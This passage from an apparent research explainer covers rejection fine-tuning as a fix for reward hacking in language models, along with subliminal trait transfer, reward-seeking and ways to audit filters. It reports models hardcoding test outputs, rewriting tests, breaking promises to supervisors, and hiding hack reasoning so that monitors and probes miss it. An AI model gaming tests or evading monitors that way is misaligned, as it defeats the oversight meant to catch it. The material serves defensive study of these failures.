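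Azarbal and colleagues also trained a model only on hacks, keeping the system prompt. It hacked only slightly more than a model trained on the honest answers without the prompt. A commenter on the post objected that this comparison is misleading, because a model trained on hacks alongside an instruction to hack may simply learn to follow the instruction. When the researchers removed the prompt in both cases, training on the hacks had the larger effect.

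The experiment shows what happens when a developer selects answers by honesty alone, without the reward check used in rejection fine-tuning. An honest program fails the incorrect test, so requiring every test to pass would have kept only hacks.

### What the honest answers taught the model

Many of the answers were legitimate programs with reasoning about how to pass the tests. In the final set, 50% of the reasoning traces mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% pointed out that one was incorrect. In the smallest-integer problem, the model noticed the incorrect test, considered adding a special case for it, and then wrote the correct program. The filter correctly kept this answer, but training on it also made the model more likely to reason this way.

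An invented example shows how this could increase hacking. Suppose the model hacks in 45% of answers whose reasoning discusses how to pass the wrong test, and in 2% of the rest. The system prompt raises the share of answers with such reasoning from 10% to 60%. Suppose also that fine-tuning makes the model copy the reasoning in the training set but leaves the 45% and 2% unchanged:

| | Reasoning about the wrong test | Hacks |
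|---|---|---|
| Before training, without the system prompt | 10% | 6.3% |
| Before training, with the system prompt | 60% | 27.8% |
| Filtered training set | 46% | 0% |
| After training, without the system prompt | 46% | 21.7% |

Hacking more than triples, although the model never trained on a hack. In practice, training on honest endings should also make the model less likely to hack after such reasoning, but the 45% and 2% rates would have to fall by about 71% to cancel the increase. One commenter suggested they might not fall that far because the model may have weaker habits about how it reasons than about its final answers, so a small training set changes the reasoning more.

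The example also suggests that the effect depends on how much the model hacks to begin with. In a model that already reasons about the wrong test in 60% of its answers, the hacking rate would fall from 27.8% to 21.7%. Azarbal and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's honest answers without the system prompt. Hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which started at high rates. All three still hacked more than they did after training on the same answers with the prompt.

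#### Why the change of prompt matters

The earlier formula for the filtered distribution explains why the control run went better. If a developer samples and trains with the same prompt, the average direction of the first training step is

Σ q(*y* | *x*) ∇log π(*y* | *x*) = ∇Z(*x*) / Z(*x*) = ∇log Z(*x*),

where the sum runs over all answers *y*, and Z(*x*) is the probability that an answer passes the filter. A small step in this direction makes passing answers more likely. With a perfect detector, those answers are all honest. Without a filter, Z(*x*) is always 1, the gradient is zero, and the model on average learns nothing from its own samples.

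This no longer holds if the developer samples answers with an instruction in the prompt and trains on them with the instruction removed. The training loss is then lowest when the model behaves as if the instruction were still there, except for the answers the filter removed. Developers use this deliberately to make a model follow an instruction without including it in every prompt, a technique called *context distillation*. In the experiment, the instruction was to pass the tests at any cost.

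Azarbal and colleagues say that this mechanism is almost certainly not why frontier models hack today. It is a risk for developers who sample with special instructions and then leave those instructions out of the training data. Training on answers from a teacher that often reasons about hacks could have the same effect, although in Countdown-Code, removing the teacher's hacks was enough to prevent it.

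#### Could the filter explain the result?

To catch hacks the judge had missed, Azarbal checked many of the answers by hand and searched the reasoning for words such as "incorrect" and "test". This turned up two or three special-cased programs, which would have made up 1% to 2% of the data, and Azarbal removed them before training. The researchers had also seen the effect earlier, in a multiple-choice version that needed no judge to identify the hacks because the model chose between an honest program and a special-cased one.

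Another commenter suggested that the filter might remove the problems where the model naturally tends to hack. The remaining problems would be ones where it tends to talk about hacking without doing it, and training on them could make it more prone to hacking elsewhere. The commenter proposed sampling several answers per problem and training on one honest answer to each, and gave an 80% probability that this would at least halve the effect in the other OpenAI models.

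Azarbal replied that the experiment already worked this way. If the model hacks a problem 80% of the time, ten samples have an 89% chance of including at least one honest answer, compared with 20% for a single sample. Few problems would therefore have dropped out, so their loss is unlikely to explain much of the result. Losing problems would still be a concern for a developer who takes only one or two samples of each.

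### Subliminal learning

The training set may also have influenced the model in a way that no reader could see. In *subliminal learning*, a model acquires a trait from another model's output even though the output has nothing to do with the trait. Cloud and colleagues first reported it in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual procedure:

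1. Give a teacher model a system prompt saying that it loves cats.
2. Ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers, and discard any output that contains anything else.
3. Fine-tune a student, which starts as a copy of the same model, on the remaining lists without the system prompt.
4. Ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student model often names the teacher model's favourite. In one set of runs by Nief and colleagues, the share of answers mentioning wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%.

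Cloud and colleagues attribute this to the shared starting weights. Under certain conditions, training a student on any output of a teacher that started from the same weights moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that much of the signal depends on a few "divergence tokens", which occur where teachers with different traits would write different tokens. Excluding those tokens from training mostly removes the effect.

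Azarbal and colleagues trained the other OpenAI models partly to test for subliminal learning. In every model, training without the system prompt led to more hacking than training with it, so they concluded that the effect was not purely subliminal. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, which had written the answers, so subliminal learning may have contributed there.

#### Can a tendency to hack pass through unrelated data?

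In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested this with a chess environment where a model can win only by cheating, for example by overwriting the board. They made Qwen3.6-27B cheat by adding a vector to its activations, had it write 100,000 number sequences, and trained copies of the original model on them. The copies cheated in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Copies trained on sequences from a model with no added vector, or with a random one, cheated in at most 7.3%.

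The chess students, however, learned from the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely next tokens, which carry more information than the written text. Rejection fine-tuning uses only the text. Two other experiments by Dubiński and colleagues are closer to that setup. In one, a teacher trained to count letters answered 11,000 unrelated requests, and a student trained on the text of those answers improved at counting from 27.3% to 44.1%. In the other, a teacher learned to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. A student trained on text alone needed 4.5 million number sequences to pick up this behavior, 50 times as many as with the probabilities, and showed it at most 17.0% of the time.

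Filtering by content doesn't seem to help. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) describes student models that picked up a preference for destructive actions from a teacher's filtered task records. A language model added as a second filter removed one of 1,200 records. Transfer averaged 41.8% with the second filter and 35.5% without it. Results varied widely between runs, so the increase may be chance, but there is no sign that the second filter reduced transfer.

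#### How reliable is the effect?

Nief and colleagues regard subliminal learning as a fragile side effect of training LoRA adapters instead of the whole model. They found that it was strongest with adapters of moderate size and disappeared with full fine-tuning. It also depended on the prompt, as the wolf figure fell from 50.4% to 12.9% when they tested the student without the system prompt used in its training.

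*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) did find the effect when training a whole model, though the model had only 160 million parameters. It also found a much weaker effect between models with different starting weights. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference for the teacher's animal than any control did, and the median increase among those students was 35.3 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the pretraining data both differed, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points.

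A shared base model therefore isn't necessary, which slightly weakens the test by Azarbal and colleagues. But sharing one makes a large difference, and in rejection fine-tuning, the model that writes the answers always has the same base as the model that trains on them.

#### What this means for repairing a checkpoint

If a developer fine-tunes a checkpoint on its own answers with the same prompts, the teacher and student start out identical. The student has no new trait to acquire, but it may keep its existing tendency to hack.

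The risk is greater if the developer samples from a checkpoint that has begun to hack and trains the original model on the filtered answers. The two models share a base, so the answers could pass on some of the checkpoint's tendency to hack even if none of them is a hack. None of the experiments above tested this case. A developer could test for this by comparing the resulting model with one trained on honest answers from the original model.

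Excluding divergence tokens would be a poor remedy here. The checkpoint also differs from the original model in the useful things it learned, so the exclusion would remove many tokens the developer wants to train on.

*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites an experiment that offers some reassurance to developers who plan several rounds of training. The experiment restarted from the base model in every round and followed seven traits. The traits usually faded or held steady, and in the rare runs where one grew stronger, the model's writing got worse.

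The detector can also pass its own traits to the model if the developer uses it in reinforcement learning. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a judge's scores alone can transfer its preference to a policy trained with GRPO. The study did not detect this transfer when the judge was built on a different model from the policy, which is a reason not to use a copy of the policy as its judge.

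### The same behaviour for different reasons

A model may avoid a hack because the user wants the task done properly, or because it expects a grader to check. If both motives lead to the same answer, the filter keeps it either way, and nothing in the fine-tuning data favours one motive over the other.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. This differs from reward hacking, because a model can learn a specific hack, such as skipping difficult tests, without representing the grader, and a reward-seeking model can behave well wherever the grader rewards good behaviour.

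To tell the motives apart, researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI changed what models believed about the grader. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader rewards finishing the task by any means and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. The first copy should be more honest than the second if the model follows its developer, and less honest if it follows the grader.

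The experiment used two preferences because changing only one gave ambiguous results. A model that reads that graders like a certain coding style may conclude that users like it too, and adopt the style to please users.

In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for the task. Højmark and colleagues ran the test on an early and a late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3, from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise:

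| | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 40% | 24% |
| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% |

If a developer filtered answers that the late checkpoint gave while believing that the grader rewards honesty, 91% would pass. With correct labels, the training set would contain no broken promises. Yet the same checkpoint broke its promise in 87% of runs when it believed the opposite. Fine-tuning on the 91% might make the model more honest in general, or it might only strengthen its belief that graders reward honesty in this kind of task, and the developer couldn't tell which from the training data.

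In a second test, where the model had to falsify a report to succeed, the late checkpoint also showed a much larger gap than the early one. In tests of harmless coding-style choices, the tendency to side with the grader rose on average over the run, though the evidence was mixed on some tasks. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained separate models to please users, graders or the company's leadership. The method mostly identified whom each model had been trained to please, but it was less reliable for the model trained to please users.

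A policy whose answers need filtering may be especially likely to be reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to hack. In a test of coding style, this training raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. They also cite MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) as evidence that training on overt hacks makes models misbehave on prompts unlike those in training. Filtering prevents further training on hacks, but a checkpoint from a run that rewarded hacking has already been trained on some.

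Nobody has yet measured whether rejection fine-tuning reduces reward-seeking. It is less likely than reinforcement learning to increase reward-seeking, because it doesn't directly reward the policy for passing the detector's check. But correct labels alone are not evidence that reward-seeking has gone away.

### Filtering the reasoning as well

Honest answers can contain reasoning about hacks, so a developer could filter them by their reasoning too. Dropping those that state an intention to pass the tests would leave about 99 of the 146 answers, and dropping every answer that mentions the tests would leave 73. A developer with ten samples per problem could instead choose an honest answer with clean reasoning wherever there is one, which would lose fewer problems.

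In the comments, Azarbal guessed that halving the share of answers that mention tests would reduce the effect by about 40% in GPT-4o-mini and 70% in the other models. Mentioning a test case is often innocent. Azarbal found clearly suspicious reasoning in only two of ten randomly sampled answers, so a strict filter would remove a lot of ordinary reasoning.

This remedy could also make the model harder to monitor. If a model only sometimes writes down that it is considering a hack, the filter removes the samples where it does and keeps those where it doesn't. The fine-tuned model may then consider hacks just as often but mention them less. In reinforcement learning, as described earlier, penalising such reasoning can lead a model to hide its intention and keep hacking. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* adds that the penalty may improve performance in the short run,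 which can make it look successful. A single round of filtering puts less pressure on the model than a penalty does, but it also favours leaving the reasoning unstated.

Some of the relevant reasoning never appears in the text. In the tests by Højmark and colleagues, the o3 checkpoints mentioned the grader in 30% to 32% of runs but took actions aimed at it in 39% to 42%. A filter that caught every mention would still have missed some of the runs with those actions.

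Rewriting the suspicious passages carries a similar risk. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) reports that training on mathematical reasoning rewritten in the style of various personas made models harder to monitor, even though the training included no instructions to hide anything.

Developers may be able to undo some of this damage. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a model for reasoning that makes its output easier to predict. For a prompt *x*, reasoning *z* and output *o*, the reward is

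(1 / |*o*|) · [log π(*o* | *x*, *z*) − log(average of π(*o* | *x*, *z*ₖ))],

where |*o*| is the length of the output and the *z*ₖ are all the pieces of reasoning that the model wrote for that prompt. Generic reasoning that would fit any output earns nothing. The method also limits how much the output may change for a given piece of reasoning, which discourages the model from inventing a private code. It uses no labels from a monitor, so the model isn't trained against any particular one.

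Anwar and colleagues tried this on a model they had trained to hack coding tests while hiding the hacks from a monitor. The monitor's recall rose from 1.4% to 37.4%, while its false-positive rate rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. But the monitor still missed most of the hacks, so it is safer not to teach the model to hide its reasoning in the first place.

Another option is to leave the reasoning in the training set but compute the loss only on the final answer. The model would then get no direct training to write about hacks or to avoid mentioning them. One commenter on the perfect-labels experiment guessed that this would mostly eliminate the increase in hacking. Azarbal agreed that the test would be valuable, but the published experiment doesn't include it.

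### Changing the prompts instead

The simplest precaution is to fine-tune with the same prompt that produced the answers. It takes no extra work, and in the perfect-labels experiment it turned an increase in hacking into a decrease.

A developer can also reduce hacking by changing the prompt between generation and training. Azarbal and colleagues proposed a method called *recontextualisation* in a later paper, which reverses the experiment. According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), the developer generates answers with a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, then trains the model on them with a prompt that permits it. The model learns to behave as if its prompt discouraged hacking, even when the prompt allows it.

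In the invented example from earlier, if a warning reduced the share of answers that reason about the wrong test to 5%, perfect filtering would lower it to about 3%. If the model copied the reasoning in the remaining answers with the permissive prompt, its hacking rate with that prompt would fall from 27.8% to 3.2%. Recontextualisation doesn't need a detector, but a developer can combine it with one. The model may also learn to disregard part of its prompt, which could make it worse at following legitimate instructions.

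Inoculation prompting, an alternative to GRAFT, instead uses the permissive prompt for both sampling and training. The control run in the perfect-labels experiment did much the same with honest answers. The method can also work when the training data is full of hacks. Khalifa and colleagues added a sentence hinting at the loophole to the training prompts in Countdown-Code. Two Qwen models exploited the loophole nearly 100% of the time during training, but almost never after the sentence was removed.

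However, *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* cites evidence that the method only partially protects against reward hacking in reinforcement learning. The behaviour may also return when a prompt resembles the ones used in training. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) studied GPT-4.1 models fine-tuned on insecure code, with prompts that requested it for educational purposes. The models showed almost no misalignment on standard test questions, but it reappeared when the researchers made the questions more like the training prompts.

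## Testing whether the filter worked

Six checks can show whether a filter worked. The first two examine the data before fine-tuning, and the other four examine the trained model.

### Audit the kept answers

The first check is for hacks that the detector missed. The developer draws a random sample of the answers that passed the filter, and a reviewer labels each one. Suppose the reviewer reads 300 answers and finds no hacks. If a share *p* of the kept answers were hacks, the chance of drawing 300 honest ones would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives

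*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1.0%.

The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the residual hack rate is below about 1%. For any sample with no hacks, this upper bound is approximately 3 divided by the sample size.

If an audit of 300 answers found 5 hacks, the best estimate of the hack rate would be 1.7%, with a 95% upper bound of about 3.5%. In a training set of 6,200 answers, that means roughly 100 hacks and possibly more than 200. Deleting the five would barely help, so it makes more sense to look for what they have in common, improve the detector, filter again and audit a fresh sample.

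A hack rate of 1% may still be too high if reinforcement learning comes next, since 1.2% was enough to seed widespread hacking in Countdown-Code. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 answers with no hacks.

An overall bound can also hide a high hack rate on hard prompts. In the earlier example with easy and hard halves, the hard prompts supplied 12.7% of the training set, or about 38 answers in a sample of 300. Finding no hacks among those 38 answers would only bound the hack rate on hard prompts at 7.6%, so hard prompts need their own sample.

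### Audit the discarded answers

The second check is for honest answers that the filter discarded. In the earlier example with 10,000 rewarded answers, the detector discarded 3,800, of which 600 were honest. An audit of the discarded answers would therefore find that about 16% were honest. This differs from the detector's false-positive rate, which is the share of all honest answers that it wrongly flags.

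The two audits together give both of the detector's error rates. Let *K* be the number of kept answers and *k* the share of them that are hacks, and let *D* be the number of discarded answers and *a* the share of them that are honest. Then

recall = *D*(1 − *a*) / [*D*(1 − *a*) + *Kk*],

false-positive rate = *Da* / [*Da* + *K*(1 − *k*)].

Here *K* is 6,200, *k* is 12.9%, *D* is 3,800 and *a* is 15.8%, so recall is 80% and the false-positive rate is 10%. Unlike published figures, these rates measure how the detector performs on the current policy's rewarded answers.

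The developer should repeat the calculation for each topic and difficulty level, because an average of 10% could mean 2% on easy problems and 40% on hard ones. It is also useful to list the prompts for which the filter removed every answer.

### How reliable the labels are

Both audits depend on reviewers judging answers correctly. If reviewers recognise only 60% of hacks, finding none in 300 answers gives an upper bound of about 1.7% on the hack rate, instead of 1%.

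The usual measure of agreement between two labelers is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the share of answers they agree on and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. When Khalifa and colleagues tested whether hacking spread from Countdown-Code to ordinary programming problems, they used GPT-5 Nano as the judge and compared its labels with human ones. Kappa ranged from 0.60 to 0.81.

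The 0.60 came from a set where the judge and the human agreed on 96% of answers. Nearly all the answers were probably honest, so chance agreement was about 90%. If the judge and the human each flagged about 5% of answers, then each flagged about three in five of the answers the other did. Raw agreement is therefore a poor guide when hacks are rare, as they should be after filtering.

Some of the HumanEval figures also look wrong. Several list 75% agreement and a kappa of about 0.70, but with yes-or-no labels, kappa can be at most 0.53 at that level of agreement. The labels may have had more than two categories. The LeetCode figures, which include both ends of the range, don't have this problem.

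Labelers also need a rule for separating hacks from bugs. Khalifa and colleagues describe a program that mishandled overlapping time intervals but passed the visible tests because none contained an overlap. They count this as a bug, whereas a program that checks for the visible inputs and returns the expected outputs counts as a hack. Both programs could fail hidden tests, so someone has to read the code to tell them apart.

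*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tests judge models on longer and subtler examples. Its benchmark, also called TRACE but unrelated to the detector of that name, contains 517 synthetic coding conversations, 268 of them with hacks. Three software engineers reviewed the conversations and did not always agree on whether one contained a hack (κ = 0.776).

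When given one conversation at a time, the best judge, GPT-5.2, had a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for hacks and honest work) of 45%. Random guessing would score about 50% on a set this evenly split. Claude Opus 4.5 never flagged honest work as a hack, but it missed most of the hacks. These were the leading models of January 2026, and newer ones may do better.

GPT-5.2's score rose to 63% when it could compare several conversations. The judges also did better when more of the conversations in a group were honest, which helps when auditing filtered data, since most of it should be honest. They were much better at recognising test tampering than hacks that depended on context, such as using leaked information. They tended to excuse a hack if the user in the conversation had accepted the result.

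### Test with the loophole open and closed

The third check shows whether the model has become more honest, more capable, both or neither. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained small models on LeetCode problems and let them rewrite the test function. They measured hacking when the models could still rewrite it and coding ability when they couldn't, so hacks couldn't inflate the ability scores.

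For a filter, the developer should run both tests on the fine-tuned model, the starting checkpoint and the model trained on a random subset. The table gives the likely meaning of each change:

| Honest solve rate, loophole closed | Hacks among passing answers, loophole open | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Falls | The filter worked |
| Rises | Stays the same or rises | The model learned the task, but missed hacks kept the hacking going |
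| Stays the same or falls | Falls | The model hacks less, but the filter removed too much useful data or the model has stopped trying |
| Falls | Rises | The training set taught the model to hack |

The total pass rate with the loophole open can't replace the second column, because it counts both honest solutions and hacks. Khalifa and colleagues use passing answers as the denominator because a model that fails every test would otherwise appear perfectly honest.

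### Measure with a method that played no part in training

The fourth check is for hacks that the detector misses. Zhou and Tao (2026) show in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* that a detector's own scores can be badly misleading. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on short Python problems with one visible test, which the model could pass by hardcoding the output. Two of their detectors cut the reasoning short to measure how early the model had settled on its final answer, and training penalised settling early. One detector used five cuts and the other used one.

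At the end of training, the median detector score was zero in all six runs. Held-out tests gave a very different picture:

| Detector | Answers that passed the visible test but failed a held-out test, by seed |
|---|---|
| Five cuts | 16%, 94%, 88% |
| One cut | 93%, 13%, 9% |

Some of these failures may be ordinary bugs, but bugs can't explain the large differences between seeds. In the runs with the most hacking, the model had learned to begin with generic planning text, so it didn't commit to the hack until after the cut, and the final program still hardcoded the output.

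Zhou and Tao also read 90 failed answers from the three runs with less hacking and judged 88 to be real attempts at a general solution. This check matters because hacking can also disappear when a model stops solving anything, which had happened in an earlier run that they discarded.

#### Why another judge may not be enough

A judge that played no part in training may miss many of the same hacks as the one that did. Wong and colleagues found a likely reason in the text of the hacks. When training included a judge penalty, the share of hacks with an explanation after the code rose from 5% to 29%, and the share that printed labeled test cases rose from 5% to 21%. Judge accuracy was slightly lower when either feature was present, and there is no obvious reason why such reassuring text would fool only one judge.

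Deshpande and colleagues found that their three best judges agreed with each other on 90.9% of conversations (κ = 0.81), about as often as a single model agreed with itself across repeated runs (90.1%, κ = 0.80). Using a different model therefore added little more variety than rerunning the same one. The high agreement also didn't mean the judges were accurate, since the best of them scored only 63%.

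A developer could also use ImpossibleBench, which Jiang and colleagues cite as a behavioural check, in addition to the hidden tests and counterfactual test suggested earlier. ImpossibleBench's tests contradict the task description, so a model can pass only by violating the description, and every pass is evidence of hacking.

#### Telling a cured model from a blinded detector

A falling flag rate can mean that the model hacks less or that the detector misses more. In the earlier three-round example, the flag rate fell by two thirds while hacking increased. The developer needs two more figures to interpret it, namely the hacking rate from an independent method and the detector's recall on recent hacks:

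| Flag rate | Independent hacking rate | Recall on recent hacks | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls | Steady | The model is cured, at least of the hacks tested |
| Falls | Steady or rises | Falls | The detector is blinded |
| Falls | Falls | Falls | The model hacks less, but the detector may miss a relapse |
| Near zero from the start | High | Near zero | The detector never worked in this setting |

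Zhou and Tao give an example of the last case. They validated an activation probe at the end of the model's code, but during training they read it after an added exchange about whether the model had answered truthfully. The probe's scores were close to zero from the first step, and the model ended up hacking in 95% to 97% of its answers.

For a probe, the developer can measure recall on a fixed set of known hacks, as Wong and colleagues did. A fixed set doesn't work for a judge that reads only the text, because the text is the same before and after training. The developer has to collect new hacks from the trained model, identify them with an independent method, and measure how many the judge flags. Prompting the model to cheat produces examples quickly, but Zhou and Tao cite evidence that detectors trained on prompted hacks may miss those that arise in reinforcement learning.

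### Continue with reinforcement learning

The fifth check shows whether the model still has a tendency to hack that ordinary testing doesn't reveal. Hacking can be almost absent after fine-tuning and return under reinforcement learning, as it did in Countdown-Code. The developer can train copies of the filtered model and the random-subset model with the loophole open. If hacking returns as quickly in both, the filter has done little to prevent its return.

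The test has to run long enough to catch hacking that fades and then returns, which Wu and Tang saw in both of their models, across five seeds. For about the first 10 steps, the models often rewrote the tests, but the rewritten tests included checks that the models' own programs failed. The models then mostly tried to solve the problems honestly. From about step 25, they rewrote the tests again, now with print statements that always passed. A developer who stopped at step 20 would have concluded that the hacking had gone away by itself.

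Counting failed attempts to hack as well as successful ones gives an earlier warning, because the first attempts earned little reward. The test should also include hard problems, because one of the models never returned to hacking when Wu and Tang switched to easier ones. Hacking returned sooner when they limited how many correct answers could contribute to each update.

#### Estimating hacks that are still rare

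It would be useful to detect a tendency to hack before any hacks appear. EleutherAI tried this with importance sampling, which makes a rare event more common and then corrects for having done so. The procedure was as follows:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on hacked solutions with no reasoning. This copy is the donor.
2. Have the donor write reasoning and solutions for coding problems.
3. Give the original model the first few words of the donor's reasoning and let it finish the answer.
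4. Count the hacks, weighting each by *p*/*q*, where *p* is the probability that the original model would have written those opening words itself and *q* is the probability that the donor would.

Suppose the donor writes a certain opening once in 100 answers and the original model would write it once in a million. Each hack that follows this opening counts as 0.0001 of a hack. Averaging these counts over all attempts gives the estimated hacking rate.

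EleutherAI tested this on GPT-OSS-20b while fine-tuning it on hacks, so the true rate rose in a predictable way:

| Checkpoint | Estimated hacking rate | Rate from ordinary sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 100 | 110% | 44% |

The early estimates were up to 100,000 times too low, and some later ones were impossibly high. The method assumes that a model reasons about cheating before it cheats. But at checkpoint 15, the reasoning accompanying 62.5% of the hacks contained no words such as "exploit" or "bypass". These hacks looked accidental, and the donor's openings rarely led to hacks like them.

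The trend was more useful than the estimates themselves. The slope over the first few checkpoints perfectly separated the cases where hacking would later exceed 10% from those where it wouldn't. But there were only 16 cases, and most of the ones that didn't exceed 10% came from models that had never trained on hacks. EleutherAI considers separating these cases much easier than predicting the outcome of a real reinforcement learning run.

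A rising estimate is therefore a reason to investigate, but a low estimate is not evidence that the model is safe. Ordinary sampling gives a firmer bound. Finding no hacks in 10,000 answers puts the hack rate on those prompts below about 0.03%.

### Repeat over several seeds

The sixth check is whether the results came from luck. In Zhou and Tao's experiment, changing only the random seed moved the hacking rate from 9% to 93% with the same detector. They point out that three runs per method are too few to rank two methods. Even if all three runs hacked with one method and none did with the other, Fisher's exact test would give p = 0.1, compared with p = 0.03 for the same split with four runs each.

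It takes more runs to show that a method rarely fails. At 95% confidence, the failure rate could still be as high as 63% after three runs without hacking, and as high as 26% after ten. Each run should repeat the whole procedure, including sampling the answers and fitting the detector. Zhou and Tao used the same fitted probe for every seed, so their runs don't show how much the probe would vary if it were refitted.

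### How Xiaomi combines checks in practice

Developers of large models can rarely repeat a full training run, so they rely more on finding loopholes early. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes this for two models, the larger with 1.02 trillion parameters. When asked to fix a bug in a software project, earlier versions sometimes installed a newer release and copied the fix. Xiaomi used four defences:

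1. **Corrective examples.** Before reinforcement learning, Xiaomi took recorded hacks and had the model reflect on its mistake, rewrite the faulty step and continue properly. The model then trained on these corrected versions.
2. **Cleaning.** Xiaomi removed leftover build files and later project history, and blocked network access to published fixes.
3. **Adversarial screening.** A separate "hack agent" searched the environments for remaining loopholes. Xiaomi fixed what it found and ran it again, until it could no longer hack any of them.
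4. **Auditing during training.** Xiaomi regularly examined recorded attempts for new hacks and used the findings to fix the environments. On many coding tasks, a grader model also set the reward of confirmed hacks to zero.

The corrective examples use hacks that a filter would discard. Xiaomi reports that these examples improved the model's behaviour but gives no figures for their separate effect. The examples also leave reasoning about hacks in the training data. Such reasoning increased hacking in the perfect-labels experiment, although in the corrective examples it goes on to reject the hack.

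Xiaomi also audited the tests. An agent attempted each coding task four times. An auditing agent then worked out what a correct solution required and compared its own verdict on each attempt with the reward. A passing answer that it judged wrong suggested the tests were too weak, and a failing answer that it judged right suggested they were too strict. A filter could be checked the same way, by comparing an auditing agent's verdicts with the filter's decisions to keep or discard answers.

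Xiaomi's process confirmed hacks in fewer than 2% of attempts throughout training. With about 25,000 attempts per step, that could still be up to 500 hacks in a single step. Like any flag rate, the figure also leaves out hacks that the process missed.

A separate audit checked whether a project's maintainers would want the code. Without the grader's comparisons of code quality, models increasingly hid errors, relaxed validation and added speculative workarounds to pass the tests. A search for copied solutions alone would have missed these behaviors.
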